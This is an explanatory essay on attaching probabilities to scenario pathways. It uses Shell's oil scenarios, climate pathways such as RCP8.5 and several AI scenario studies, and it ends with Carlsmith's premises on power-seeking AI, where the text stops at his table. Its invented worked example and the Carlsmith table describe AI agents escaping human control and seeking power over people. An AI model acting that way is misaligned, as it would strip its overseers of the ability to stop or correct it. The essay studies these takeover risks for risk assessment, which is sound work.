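# Combining Narrative Pathways with Numerical Scores in AI Risk Scenarios

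## What narratives and numbers each contribute

A scenario is a coherent description of one way the future could unfold. Military planners, companies and governments have written scenarios since the 1950s to think about futures they cannot predict, and several research groups now write them about artificial intelligence (AI). The author of a scenario may think it unlikely but still worth preparing for, so a scenario is not necessarily a forecast. Analysts often attach numbers to scenarios, such as a probability that the story comes true or a grade for how bad its ending would be, though planners have argued for about fifty years over whether to do so.

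### The basic terms

The word "scenario" has had two meanings, which Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, traces to different people. Herman Kahn, who brought scenarios into military planning at the RAND Corporation, meant a hypothetical sequence of events, much like the plot of a film. In the 1970s Ian Wilson at General Electric and Pierre Wack at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell used the word for alternative future states of the world, whatever steps led there. Both ideas are useful, so they need separate names. A pathway is the ordered sequence of events and states that leads from the present to an end state, and the end state is the condition of the world in which the pathway finishes. Here is an invented pathway:

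1. By the end of 2028 two leading AI developers automate most of their own research.
2. Each then cuts its safety testing before releases, for fear of falling behind the other.
3. An AI agent that one of them released in haste disables payment systems in several countries for a week.
4. The developers' home governments take over the work and run it in secret.

The end state is a world of secret, state-run AI programmes. A war or a spying scandal could also lead there without a payment failure.

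Pathway probability is the probability that every step of one specified pathway occurs. Suppose an analyst gives the four steps of a pathway to secret state programmes probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, each assuming the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying them gives a pathway probability of 2%. Outcome probability is the probability that the world reaches the end state by any pathway, including those nobody has written down. If all the other pathways to secret state programmes add up to 10%, the outcome probability is 12%, and quoting 2% as the chance of such programmes understates it by a factor of six.

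The figures for steps two to four are conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one event given that another has occurred. *A probabilistic cross‐impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis* (Roponen and Salo, 2023) describes a card game that used such probabilities, designed in the 1960s by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer for the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company. Each card carried an uncertain event and its probability. Players rolled a die to decide whether the event happened, and if it did, they turned the card over to see how the probabilities of the other events changed. Cross-impact analysis grew out of this game and still uses such adjustments. Roponen and Salo express each one as a multiplier, the conditional probability divided by the unconditional one. In the invented pathway, the developers might cut testing with probability 0.4 if they have automated their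 research and 0.1 if they have not. If the probability of automation is 0.5, the unconditional probability of a cut is 0.25, and the multiplier is 0.4 / 0.25 = 1.6.

A distance score measures how far a state is from a desired state, which is the end state a named group has said it wants. The group also chooses the dimensions to score. Suppose a group wants outside inspectors in every large AI developer and wants governments to share accident reports. It grades each dimension from 0 (as desired) to 4 (the opposite). It gives the secret programmes 4 for inspection and 3 for sharing, which add up to a distance score of 7 out of 8.

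The grades form an ordinal scale, which gives only their order. The gap from 1 to 2 need not equal the gap from 3 to 4, but adding the grades treats every gap as the same size. Ordinal scales are common in scenario work. *Using cross‐impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment* (Salo, Tosoni and colleagues, 2021) cites one that runs from −3, for two developments that are very unlikely to occur together, through 0, for independence, to 3, where one development brings on the other. An expert who marks one pair 2 and another pair 1 is saying that the first pair fits together better, not that it is twice as likely.

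An instability score can measure either how unstable a state is or how much it destabilises the world. Neither quantity has a standard measure, so readers need to know how a score was calculated before they can interpret it. Suppose ten experts are asked whether a state would last two years if nobody changed policy, and the score is the number who say no. If seven say no about the secret programmes, that state scores 7 out of 10. If the experts were instead asked whether the programmes make war between other countries more likely, a 7 would measure something different and could not be compared with the first score.

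Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 20% chance, about one in five of them happens. Judging calibration takes a long record of forecasts, because one event can hardly establish or refute it. That record barely exists for forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people. The RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

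### What a story adds

A good narrative explains a mechanism. Shell's oil scenarios of the early 1970s are the classic case, and Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, describes how his team built them. Oil companies expected production to follow demand, which would have required Saudi Arabia to pump 20 million barrels a day by 1985. Shell's planners asked what each producing government would want. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend, and inflation eroded money in the bank but not oil in the ground. Iran could spend the money, but its reserves would begin to shrink, so it had reason to prefer higher prices to higher output. The team compared the exporters' reserves and their ability to absorb revenue, and found no country with ample reserves and a large capacity to spend. The planners concluded that no exporter had a motive to produce as much as the forecasts required, so prices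 would rise sharply. Even a correct price forecast would not have contained this reasoning.

A mechanism also shows where someone could intervene. In the invented pathway, an agreement between the two developers on a minimum period of safety testing would act on the second step, and payment systems with an offline fallback would act on the third. Neither intervention can be inferred from the 2% figure. Sarma and colleagues see the same defect in forecasts generally, because an official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance.

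Writing a story can also bring up events and connections that nobody had listed, whereas a table of factors can only recombine what its makers put into it. (A factor is one dimension of a scenario that can take several values, such as the intensity of competition.) Wack's first attempt at scenarios, in France, combined two obvious uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would liberalise the oil market. The four resulting scenarios didn't help anyone make decisions. The planners saw that some outcomes they had treated as open were impossible, and others nearly settled, only after they studied how the uncertainties affected each other.

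Narratives can also mislead. Roponen and Salo observe that adding detail can make a scenario more captivating, but dramatically increases the number of scenarios needed to cover the range of uncertainty. Readers may therefore find detailed scenarios more convincing even when they cover less of that range.

### What a number adds

Wack himself needed a number to judge one of Shell's 1972 scenarios, which assumed that oil would stay plentiful. The team called it the "three-miracles" scenario because three very unlikely things had to happen together. The first was that explorers would find enough oil everywhere at once. Shell's exploration staff put the chance at 30% for each oil province, and very low for all of them together. Wack gives no figure for the combination, but for only three independent provinces it would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. Each find sounds quite possible on its own, so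 the multiplication is needed to show how unlikely the whole scenario is.

Numbers also make contradictions easier to spot. Suppose an expert gives a 50% chance that developers automate their research, a 60% chance that they cut testing if they automate it, and a 25% chance that they cut testing, whether or not they automate. The first two figures imply a 30% chance that developers automate and then cut testing, which exceeds her 25% for cuts overall. Readers would probably miss the contradiction if she had written only that "automation may well come, cuts would then be likely, though on the whole they are doubtful."

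The strongest reason to use numbers, however, is that they can be added up across scenarios, and Salo and colleagues make this case most sharply. Ten factors with five possible values each yield nearly ten million combinations, whereas a typical exercise works out between four and eight scenarios. An estimate of total risk has to include the unwritten combinations too. In an invented example, if the written scenarios that end in disaster have a joint probability of 2% and a hundred unwritten ones have 0.03% each, the total risk is 5%, two and a half times the figure from the written set alone. Salo and colleagues, whose own example is a nuclear waste repository, point out that counting only the written scenarios underestimates risk, when a safety assessment should err toward overestimating it. Filtering scenarios for internal consistency does not solve the problem. In one published example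 that they discuss, a popular non-probabilistic filter kept 3 combinations out of 324, and they construct a case in which it keeps none. They concede that an analyst who deliberately looks for dangerous combinations may still reach a sound conclusion, but she has no theory for checking whether she has looked far enough.

Finally, numbers let others see when a forecast was wrong. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Wack could criticize the forecasters for missing by 3.9 percentage points because they had committed to a figure. Readers can check his own 1972 scenarios in the same way because he gave a date for the oil disruption. He put it in 1975, and it came in the autumn of 1973.

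### The dispute over probabilities

Wack objected to forecasts mainly because they are usually right. Forecasters assume that tomorrow will be much like today, and the assumption holds for years, so managers come to rely on it. It then fails just when a whole strategy depends on it. He thought better technique would not help, because the environment itself had become unstable. He wanted managers to change how they pictured the world, and he judged that an "avalanche of numbers" had kept the older planning meetings from achieving this. A colleague recalled him calling probability analysis, along with mechanical modelling, "an enemy to thinking". Harvard Business Review (2013) likewise found that the tradition he and Edward Newland founded at Shell had never really been about prediction.

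His successors added practical objections, which Millett collects. Once one scenario is labelled "most likely", managers plan for it and neglect the others, even though an unlikely one may pose the greater threat. Probabilities also look more exact than they are. Teams can usually agree that a story is plausible but seldom agree on how probable it is, so asking for figures undermines an exercise meant to bring people together.

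The usual remedy in this tradition is to treat all the scenarios as equally likely, but this does not solve the problem. If three equally likely scenarios cover the future between them, each has a probability of one third. That is a strong claim, and adding a fourth scenario changes the figure to one quarter. Wack also made judgements of likelihood. He called one family of scenarios the most likely outcome and a year later dropped most of the rival family as implausible, but he declined to put figures on those judgements.

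Millett, who worked on more than 100 scenario projects, mostly with software that computed probabilities, argues for attaching probabilities to scenarios. In his experience, executives favour scenarios that suit the company's culture or hopes, even when planners tell them to treat all scenarios equally. When they have to state a probability, they also have to explain it, and colleagues can then challenge the explanation. Millett helped to develop the software and ran a consultancy in the field, so he had an interest in this conclusion, though he accepts that some organisations do better without figures. Wack's results at Shell, without probabilities, were also limited. By his own account, no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were really acting on the 1972 scenarios in the months that followed.

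Computational methods cannot answer all of the objections. Roponen and Salo take up seven that James Derbyshire set out in 2017 and claim to meet three of them to some extent. One of the three is openness, the problem that nobody can distribute probabilities over outcomes until all the outcomes are listed. They reply that analysts can add factors later, or split an outcome into parts, without discarding the judgements they already have. This helps only when someone has noticed a gap, so it does not address events that nobody has thought of. They write that computation cannot readily resolve the other four objections, which include the subjectivity of the judgements and the fact that the world's regularities change. For these they look to sound elicitation, meaning structured procedures for obtaining numerical judgements from experts.

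Current work on AI leans towards Wack's emphasis on scenarios. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, recommend scenario analysis to AI developers but rate cross-impact analysis only as "encouraged", their weaker grade. Sarma and colleagues advise officials to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not as point estimates to optimise around, much as defence planners prepare for an attack without first agreeing on its odds. Convergence Analysis, a research group, proposes developing scenarios first and using them to help identify the questions worth forecasting. The UK government chose not to give likelihoods in its 2026 AI scenarios.

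CFG, a European think tank, calls its AI scenarios "not predictive", and its selection method shows why. Its team started from nine yes-or-no factors, which allow 512 combinations, discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types. It discarded, for example, futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models for free and no large-scale misuse follows. The team says it left these out because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because they were unlikely. The share of published scenarios that involve misuse therefore reflects what the team chose to include and is not an estimate of how likely misuse is.

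### The climate scenarios as a test

Climate researchers have long published scenarios without probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions in the twenty-first century. Researchers produced the scenarios using six computer models and a wide range of assumptions, and did not assign a probability to any scenario.

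The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* the following May, arguing in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (Schneider, 2001) that a response to global warming had to begin with an assessment of how likely it was. Policymakers need odds to decide how much to spend on hedging, he argued, and if experts withheld theirs, users would supply their own. Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) replied in the same journal with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. Nakicenovic had led the scenario report. They wrote that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur". Their position is well founded because emissions depend on decisions that people have yet to make, so the probability of a high-emission future depends partly on whether those who read the estimate act on it.

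The history of RCP8.5 fits Schneider's worry rather well. RCP8.5 was the highest pathway in a later generation of scenarios, named after the extra heating it implies by 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. In it, nations expand their use of fossil fuels and make no effort to cut emissions, and the world ends the century about 4.5°C warmer than before industrialisation. As a baseline, it describes what would follow if nobody acted. People called it "business as usual", and the phrase lasted. *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead* (Pielke, 2026) quotes two senior American scientists who in 2021 still defended the phrase as accurate for a pathway with no climate policies in place. In 2026, *The worst-case climate scenario just got better*, in the news magazine The Week, again introduced RCP8.5 as the "business-as-usual" model. A reader who takes "usual" to mean "expected" drops the condition that no climate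 policies are in place and adds a probability that the scenario's makers never gave.

This one case does not show that a published figure would have prevented the misreading. A better label might have been just as effective.

Through 2025, climate modellers still used a set of scenarios topped by SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5. In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) replaced that set with seven scenarios, running from "very low" to "high", in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They judged that the old top level had become implausible, citing the cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. Pielke, a long-standing critic of the pathway, welcomes the change but disputes that cheap renewables or policy brought it about. The old quarrel depends on which of them is right. If Van Vuuren and colleagues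 are, RCP8.5 was once a real possibility that people's choices have since ruled out, and any probability assigned in 2001 would have needed repeated revision. If the pathway was never plausible, a low probability at the outset could have spared researchers and governments a great deal of misdirected work.

The practice has changed less than the headlines suggest. Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, an explainer of September 2026, still describes a handful of scenarios that span a wide range of plausible outcomes, chosen because the future is uncertain. But calling a pathway implausible judges its likelihood without giving a figure, and readers have again supplied their own estimates. Pielke takes the word to mean that the old scenarios "describe impossible futures". The Week's phrase is "largely considered improbable". *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster,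 reproduces a post in which President Trump treated the pathway as an IPCC prediction that had turned out "WRONG!"

Retiring a pathway does not rule out its end state, either. The new highest scenario leads to about 3.5°C of warming by 2100 on a central estimate. IAMC, the modellers' own consortium, warns in *Scenarios for CMIP7* that warming under this scenario could still exceed 4°C, because the climate may respond more strongly to emissions than the central estimate assumes.

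## Writing a pathway that can be scored

Scenario authors mostly write continuous prose, which can't be given a probability until someone decides which events make up the story, when each must happen, and what would count as its happening. In an invented first draft of a pathway, competition between AI developers loosens oversight, and AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, receive broad authority in critical services. Their failures go unnoticed. Dependence on the agents makes them too hard to withdraw, and people permanently lose effective control. Two careful readers could watch the next ten years and still disagree about whether any of this had happened.

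### From prose to events

The first step is to set the horizon, the date by which the pathway must be complete. An event has more chances to occur in a longer period, so probabilities for different horizons are not comparable. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), tells five stories about the coming years. One, A Bright Winter, ends in 2029, and another, Loss of Control, runs to 2032. Comparing their probabilities would give Loss of Control three extra years to come true. The invented pathway runs from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2036. Without the start date, a reader could count something that happened in 2025.

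The author then describes the end state in enough detail for a stranger to recognise it. A Bright Winter closes with a world in which AI "feels truly democratised", and no observer could tell whether that had happened. The invented end state is more specific. In at least one G7 country, the people legally in charge of the electricity grid and the main payment system permanently lose the power to stop or overrule the AI agents that run both systems.

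With both ends fixed, the author can split the story into events. In Decentralised Mayhem, the alternative to A Bright Winter, a research collective breaks the safeguards on a fictional company's model by December 2027, and an outsider could check that. Trust in digital news also "erodes" in this ending, but a trend like that has no moment at which it has happened. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, runs into the same difficulty when mapping six risks, each as a hazard (a potential source of harm), an event and a consequence. For wars that grow out of an AI race, Chin's entry under "event" is "could be triggered by any event", which leaves an estimator nothing to work with. For environmental damage Chin finds no single event at all, because the harm builds up continuously. Gradual changes become scorable only when the author sets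 a threshold and a date, as in this version of the invented pathway:

| Step | What an outsider would have to find | By the end of | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Competition loosens oversight | Two of the five largest AI developers drop or shorten a safety test that they had published as a condition of release, and name a rival's product as a reason | 2028 | – |
| 2. Agents receive broad authority in critical services | In at least one G7 country, the operators of the grid and the main payment system let AI agents act without a person approving each action | 2030 | 1, weakly |
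| 3. Failures go unnoticed | In that country, operators miss more than half of the agents' serious errors over a full year | 2032 | 1 and 2 |
| 4. Dependence makes withdrawal too costly | A government review there considers a return to human operation and rejects it because of the cost | 2034 | 2 and 3 |
| 5. People lose effective control for good | The people legally in charge try to stop or overrule the agents, twice and at least a year apart, and fail both times | 2036 | 3 and 4 |

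Each of these definitions has a limitation. Outsiders cannot see motives, so step 1 relies on what developers admit, and the definition misses a company that cuts a test because of rivalry but gives another reason. In step 3, errors are no longer unnoticed if someone publishes them in 2031, so the judges have to wait until after the horizon and work from archived logs, if the operators have kept them. Nobody can confirm in 2036 that a loss is permanent, so step 5 uses two failed attempts as a proxy, but a country might fail twice and succeed in 2038. Any probability for step 5 applies only to the proxy, and an author who quotes it as the probability of permanent loss overstates what the estimators answered.

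The last column lists the earlier events that estimators should take as given. Some of the links are logical, since agents without authority over the grid cannot make unnoticed errors in running it. Others are causal, and an author can easily take these for granted. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), which generates scenarios by computer, provides a useful test for them. Every action must further the actor's own aims, respond to something done to the actor, or prepare for a later action that does either. After the opening move, every action must also follow from an earlier event, reply to one or undo one. Step 2 only just passes. A grid operator gains nothing from a developer's shortened test, and would hand over authority because agents were cheaper or faster than staff. The two steps are linked only if the shortened test leads developers to release capable agents sooner,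 and the operator might well have bought such agents anyway, so the table marks the dependence as weak.

A final line under the table should cover all unwritten routes to the same end state. In this example, the line is "the end state by the end of 2036, without all five steps". These routes could include intruders seizing the agents or a parliament deliberately handing over control, but most have never been described. The line must be worded so that it and the written pathway together cover every way of reaching the end state without overlapping. Chin concedes that each published pathway is only one way its risk could unfold, and assigns no probabilities to the pathways.

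### Choosing the set of stories

One pathway is rarely enough, and the choice of the others affects what a total across them can mean. Abdelwahed and colleagues collect the usual criteria for scenarios from the planning literature. Each scenario should be possible, free of contradictions, relevant to the decision, and different from what the organisation already expects, and the scenarios in a set should differ in structure. The criteria do not include likelihood. A workshop that follows them typically produces three to five stories, usually based on the two factors that participants find most uncertain.

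Morphological analysis lets analysts handle more factors. Norwegian security planners and the UK government have used it. Analysts list the factors and the values each can take, form every combination, remove those containing two values that cannot coexist, and select from the rest. Suppose competition can be weak or strong, agents can advise, act with approval or act freely, and operators can keep or drop the staff who could run the service by hand. That gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations. Operators whose agents only advise still run the service themselves, so "advise" cannot go with "drop the staff". Removing the combinations with that pair leaves ten. For ten factors with five values each, analysts have 1,125 pairs to check instead of nearly ten million combinations.

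From a list of 25 factors, CFG picked nine that would change large decisions and that depended on one another as little as possible. It dropped public backlash because it was a cause of other factors, and job losses because they were a consequence of them. The team gave most of the nine a measurable threshold. For instance, "Automated AI R&D" means agents able to speed up AI research and development as a whole at least threefold. A safety agreement counts only if it binds at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China.

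The CFG team struck out every future in which the American and Chinese governments race each other without automated AI research. This fixed two of the nine yes-or-no factors and so removed 128 of the 512 combinations, a quarter of the total. CFG's stated reason is that AI would "likely not escalate as a national security priority" without the gains from such research. That is a judgement of probability, but striking out the combinations treats their probability as zero. This does little harm in CFG's set, which is meant to provoke discussion and assigns no likelihoods. In a scored set, analysts should strike out only contradictions and move the merely improbable combinations into the category of unwritten pathways, where they still count.

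The team sent drafts of the surviving stories to 20 experts, none of them employed in the industry. The published set has five scenarios with two endings each:

- The Plateau: progress stalls for lack of data and money, leading to A Bright Winter or Decentralised Mayhem.
- Big AI: a few American companies dominate, leading to The Agent Economy or Silicon Blackmail.
- Diplomacy: a serious AI incident slows development, leading to Licensed Utopia or Unstable Pause.
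- Arms Race: the United States and China compete with state backing, leading to Hot War or Multipolar World.
- Take-off: AI systems automate AI research, leading to The Cognitive Revolution or Loss of Control.

The list reflects the team's judgment and reviewers' comments as well as the grid of factors. For example, the team had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, and added Multipolar World after reviewers described a long stand-off. The team also merged some combinations of factors and dropped others, so the ten endings do not cover every possible future, and forecasters should not divide a total probability of 100% among them.

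Abdelwahed and colleagues point out another limit of morphological analysis, which is that it returns an end state but no sequence of events. Checking only the end state can also miss contradictions in the events that lead to it. In their simplified version of Shell's oil scenarios, a cartel imposes an embargo and later splits. Each event is possible when it happens, but after the split a divided cartel is still enforcing a joint embargo. They therefore require the rule "no embargo without a united cartel" to hold at every point.

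CFG wrote the sequences by hand, year by year, and let related endings share an opening. The two Plateau endings are identical until a fictional company finishes a huge training run in 2027. If the new system is only slightly better, investors pull out and the story becomes A Bright Winter; if it works, the story becomes Decentralised Mayhem. This suits scoring because estimators judge the shared events once and then concentrate on the event where the stories diverge.

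The Polyscene program generates the sequences itself. Abdelwahed and colleagues gave it the relations among six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowed stories of up to five events. Six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 32,768 possible combinations of wars, and the program found eight outcomes that its rules could reach. The eight included each of the three wars that broke out among those countries over the next five years. But the paper reports those wars, so the researchers may well have known of them when they wrote the rules. A similar exercise on shipping routes captured the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024. Like a table of factors, the program can only recombine what someone has put into it.

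### Separating writers from estimators

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the limitation that analysts cannot give a probability to a catastrophe nobody has imagined. People also tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst possible, which Nassim Taleb called the Lucretius problem. The paper divides catastrophes into those already observed, those imagined but not yet observed, and those nobody has imagined. It proposes a standing process for moving events out of the third group, in which one team writes stories about possible catastrophes and another estimates their probability and cost.

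Their precedent comes from the US Treasury. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, insurers have to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one request for data, the Treasury specified the place, time and affected area of an imaginary attack, and asked each insurer what it would lose on property damage, business interruption and workers' compensation. It did not ask how probable the attack was. The precedent therefore shows that a government can get insurers to estimate the severity of an invented event, but not whether they could estimate its frequency.

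Carpenter and colleagues define a catastrophe narrative as a graph. Each point is an event with its own context. Each arrow from one event to a later one specifies an actor, which may be a person, a machine or nature, and the actor's action. At least one route through the graph must be free of loops. Drawing the invented pathway this way shows that the table is missing an actor and an action between steps 2 and 4. For example, a grid operator might lay off the staff who can run the grid by hand.

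They add the counterfactual condition that the catastrophe must depend on some earlier human or machine action, and that an alternative action would have prevented it. A story in which disaster happens whatever anyone does fails this condition. The invented pathway meets it because an operator could prevent step 4 by keeping and training the staff, which would make withdrawal feasible. The condition makes a narrative useful to anyone hoping to intervene, but an estimate built only from such narratives leaves out catastrophes that nobody could have stopped.

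An agency, which could be a public body, a charity or an insurer, writes one narrative and sends it to a community of underwriters, the people who price insurance. They estimate its probability over a given period and the losses if it happens. Meanwhile, they update their estimates for catastrophes that really occur. The agency combines both kinds of estimate into a running total, publishes the total with the narrative, and repeats the process with a new narrative.

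Keeping the writers and underwriters apart lets the writers imagine the worst while the underwriters can still judge it extremely improbable. This works only if the underwriters' errors about frequency shrink as the imagined disaster grows, which Carpenter and colleagues assume but do not demonstrate. They also consider the case where the underwriters are as frightened as the writers. A single terrifying story can then push the total past the point at which a regulator would halt AI adoption, most easily in the early rounds.

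Their formal model treats catastrophes as random jumps in losses. The expected yearly loss from one kind of catastrophe is its frequency times its average cost. Suppose underwriters expect an AI-caused outage once in fifty years, a frequency of 0.02 a year, at a cost of $50 billion each time. The expected loss is $1 billion a year. An analyst who does not speculate systematically accounts for only part of this risk, say 30%, and so expects a loss of $0.3 billion. In general, she underestimates the expected loss by (1 − π) × λ × ξ, summed over all kinds of catastrophe, where π is the share of the risk she accounts for, λ the frequency and ξ the average cost. She also underestimates how much losses vary. If every outage costs exactly $50 billion, the standard deviation of yearly losses is about $7.1 billion on the underwriters' figures and $3.9 billion on hers.

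Carpenter and colleagues also show that systematic speculation has its largest advantage in the early rounds, and that the advantage shrinks if the casual analyst learns quickly. They find that another round is worth running as long as its benefits, including better estimates, ideas for prevention and the value of keeping options open, outweigh the resources it takes. If new dangers keep becoming imaginable, the rounds might never need to stop.

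The central result is less impressive than the algebra suggests, because it measures the casual analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate, not the true risk. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the underwriters' errors about losses average zero and that the casual analyst cannot estimate the imagined risks better than the underwriters can. Suppose the true frequency of the outage is 0.004, so the expected loss is $0.2 billion. The casual analyst's estimate of $0.3 billion is then much closer than the underwriters' $1 billion. Whether speculation improves the estimate depends on how well the underwriters judge events that have never happened, and the model gives no way to determine that.

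Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The model treats each catastrophe as independent of the last, but real attacks may come in bursts after someone discovers a new weakness. Malicious people could learn from published narratives, and an AI system with aims its developers did not intend might choose a harm that nobody had described, so some narratives should stay private. The total also leaves out catastrophes that nobody has imagined, and Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who speculate for a living may come to forget them. They report no trial of the process and write that running it is the best way to find out whether it has value. The division of labour still seems worth adopting, because it takes little effort and the person who has spent weeks making a pathway convincing is badly placed to judge how improbable it is.

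### How much detail to include

Writing a pathway in detail shows where it could be interrupted. Chin summarises gradual loss of control in three entries: AI systems gain general capabilities, they displace human labour, and people lose their autonomy. The obvious place to intervene in this version is the first step, but most people want AI to have those capabilities. Chin's fuller flowchart adds that people without jobs can no longer afford what they need to survive. This added step suggests other measures, such as managing how AI enters the economy and ensuring that people's basic needs are met.

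Every event added to a story makes that exact story less probable, so details that help an insurer estimate losses can ruin its estimate of probability. The Treasury's scenario gives a precise location so that an insurer can tell which of its policies fall inside the affected area. But the same insurer would have to say that an attack in exactly that place at exactly that hour is next to impossible, even if attacks of that general kind are not. Carpenter and colleagues do not fully resolve this problem. They ask underwriters for the probability of a specific narrative, yet use the answer to learn about a whole category of catastrophe. In their model, extra events take effort to write and reduce the error in the loss estimate, but never lower the story's probability. An agency that tried the process would need to tell its underwriters which class of events each narrative represents.

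Authors can keep most of their detail by separating what a step requires from what only explains it. In A Bright Winter, the chief executive of the leading company makes headlines with an offhand remark about an "AI winter". The remark makes the crash easier to picture, but the crash could happen without it, so nobody should score it. The grid operator's dismissal of its trained staff is a harder case. A regulator could forbid the dismissals, and step 4 would be much less likely without them, which are good reasons to score them. But staff might instead retire or lose their skills through lack of practice, and a pathway that required dismissals would exclude both possibilities. The invented pathway therefore keeps five steps and mentions dismissals only as one way the fourth could happen.

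## Calculating the probability of a pathway

Multiplying the probabilities of a pathway's steps gives the pathway's probability only if each step's probability is estimated on the condition that all the earlier steps have happened. Imagine 1,000 equally likely versions of the years 2027 to 2036. Suppose that the first step of the invented pathway, in which two leading AI developers weaken a safety test because of a rival, happens in 700 of them. The pathway can't be completed in the other 300, so the second step matters only among the 700. If operators of the grid and the payment system give AI agents broad authority in 60% of those, 420 versions remain.

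### The chain rule

The same reasoning works in symbols. The probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is P(A and B) / P(A), so P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). Treating "A and B" as a single event and repeating the step for C gives

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

This is the chain rule, and it extends to any number of events. The table applies it to the invented pathway, using probabilities that are also invented.

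| Step | Probability given all earlier steps | Versions left out of 1,000 | Probability on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Competition loosens oversight | 0.7 | 700 | 0.70 |
| 2. Agents receive broad authority | 0.6 | 420 | 0.57 |
| 3. Failures go unnoticed | 0.5 | 210 | 0.26 |
| 4. Dependence makes withdrawal too costly | 0.4 | 84 | 0.17 |
| 5. People lose effective control | 0.3 | 25 | 0.06 |

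The pathway probability is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.0252, or about 2.5%, even though each step has a probability of at least 30%.

Strictly, the estimator must take every earlier step as given, but some may not affect the probability of the step she is judging. For example, she may believe that once agents run the grid and their failures go unnoticed, the rivalry between developers no longer affects what a government review would decide. She can then ignore step 1 when she judges step 4. This is an assumption about the world, and she should write it down so that others can dispute it.

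The last column shows how likely each step is if the estimator knows nothing about the others. Agents might receive broad authority in 60% of the versions where oversight has loosened and in 50% of the rest, so the second step has a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57. The third falls much further, to 0.26, because it cannot happen without the second. Multiplying the last column gives about 0.1%, one twenty-fourth of the correct figure. An estimator can easily make this mistake if someone asks her how likely operators are to miss most of the agents' errors in 2032 without telling her to assume that agents already run the system.

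Unconditional probabilities can also make a pathway look too likely when one step would provoke people into preventing the next. In another invented story, agents cause a conspicuous blackout (probability 0.3), and the government then extends their authority (unconditional probability 0.4). Multiplying these gives 12%. But if the government would extend the agents' authority after such a blackout only one time in ten, the pathway's probability is 3%.

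Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies. They attribute this to the habit of building scenarios and estimating risk separately, with estimators quantifying whatever they can measure rather than the linked steps of a scenario.

### From one pathway to the end state

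The fifth step is the proxy for the end state. If its standalone probability covers every G7 country and every route, the 6% in the table is the probability of the outcome, and the written pathway accounts for less than half of it. An analyst can also calculate the 6% by adding the probabilities of all the routes, provided that no two routes can happen together.

Suppose that a second story, in which intruders seize the agents and lock out the people in charge, has a probability of 2%. Adding this to the 2.5% for the five-step story gives 4.5%, but if there is a 0.5% chance that both stories occur, the sum counts that chance twice. The formula P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) corrects this and gives 4%. With many stories the corrections become tedious, because the analyst has to consider every combination that could overlap. It is easier to word the second story so that it excludes the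 first, which leaves it a probability of 1.5%. If a parliament's deliberate surrender of control adds 1% outside the other two stories, and we guess another 1% for routes that nobody has described, the total is 2.5 + 1.5 + 1 + 1 = 6%.

If the analyst splits the invented pathway by whether the grid's trained staff were dismissed or had retired, she might get two pathways of about 1.3% each, but people are no less likely to lose control. An end state with sixty mutually exclusive pathways at 1% each has a probability of 60%, even though each pathway is unlikely. Small overestimates accumulate when an analyst adds the probabilities of pathways. If she overestimates each of twenty pathways by one percentage point, she overestimates the probability of the end state by twenty points.

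### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, applies the chain rule to a complete argument for existential catastrophe by 2070. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as scientific research or military strategy), make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would let them do. Carlsmith calls these APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). He loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilisation could realistically reach.

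Each premise in the table is conditional on the earlier ones. The last column gives the median answers of superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) whom the company Good Judgment recruited to assess the same premises.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 90% |
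| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
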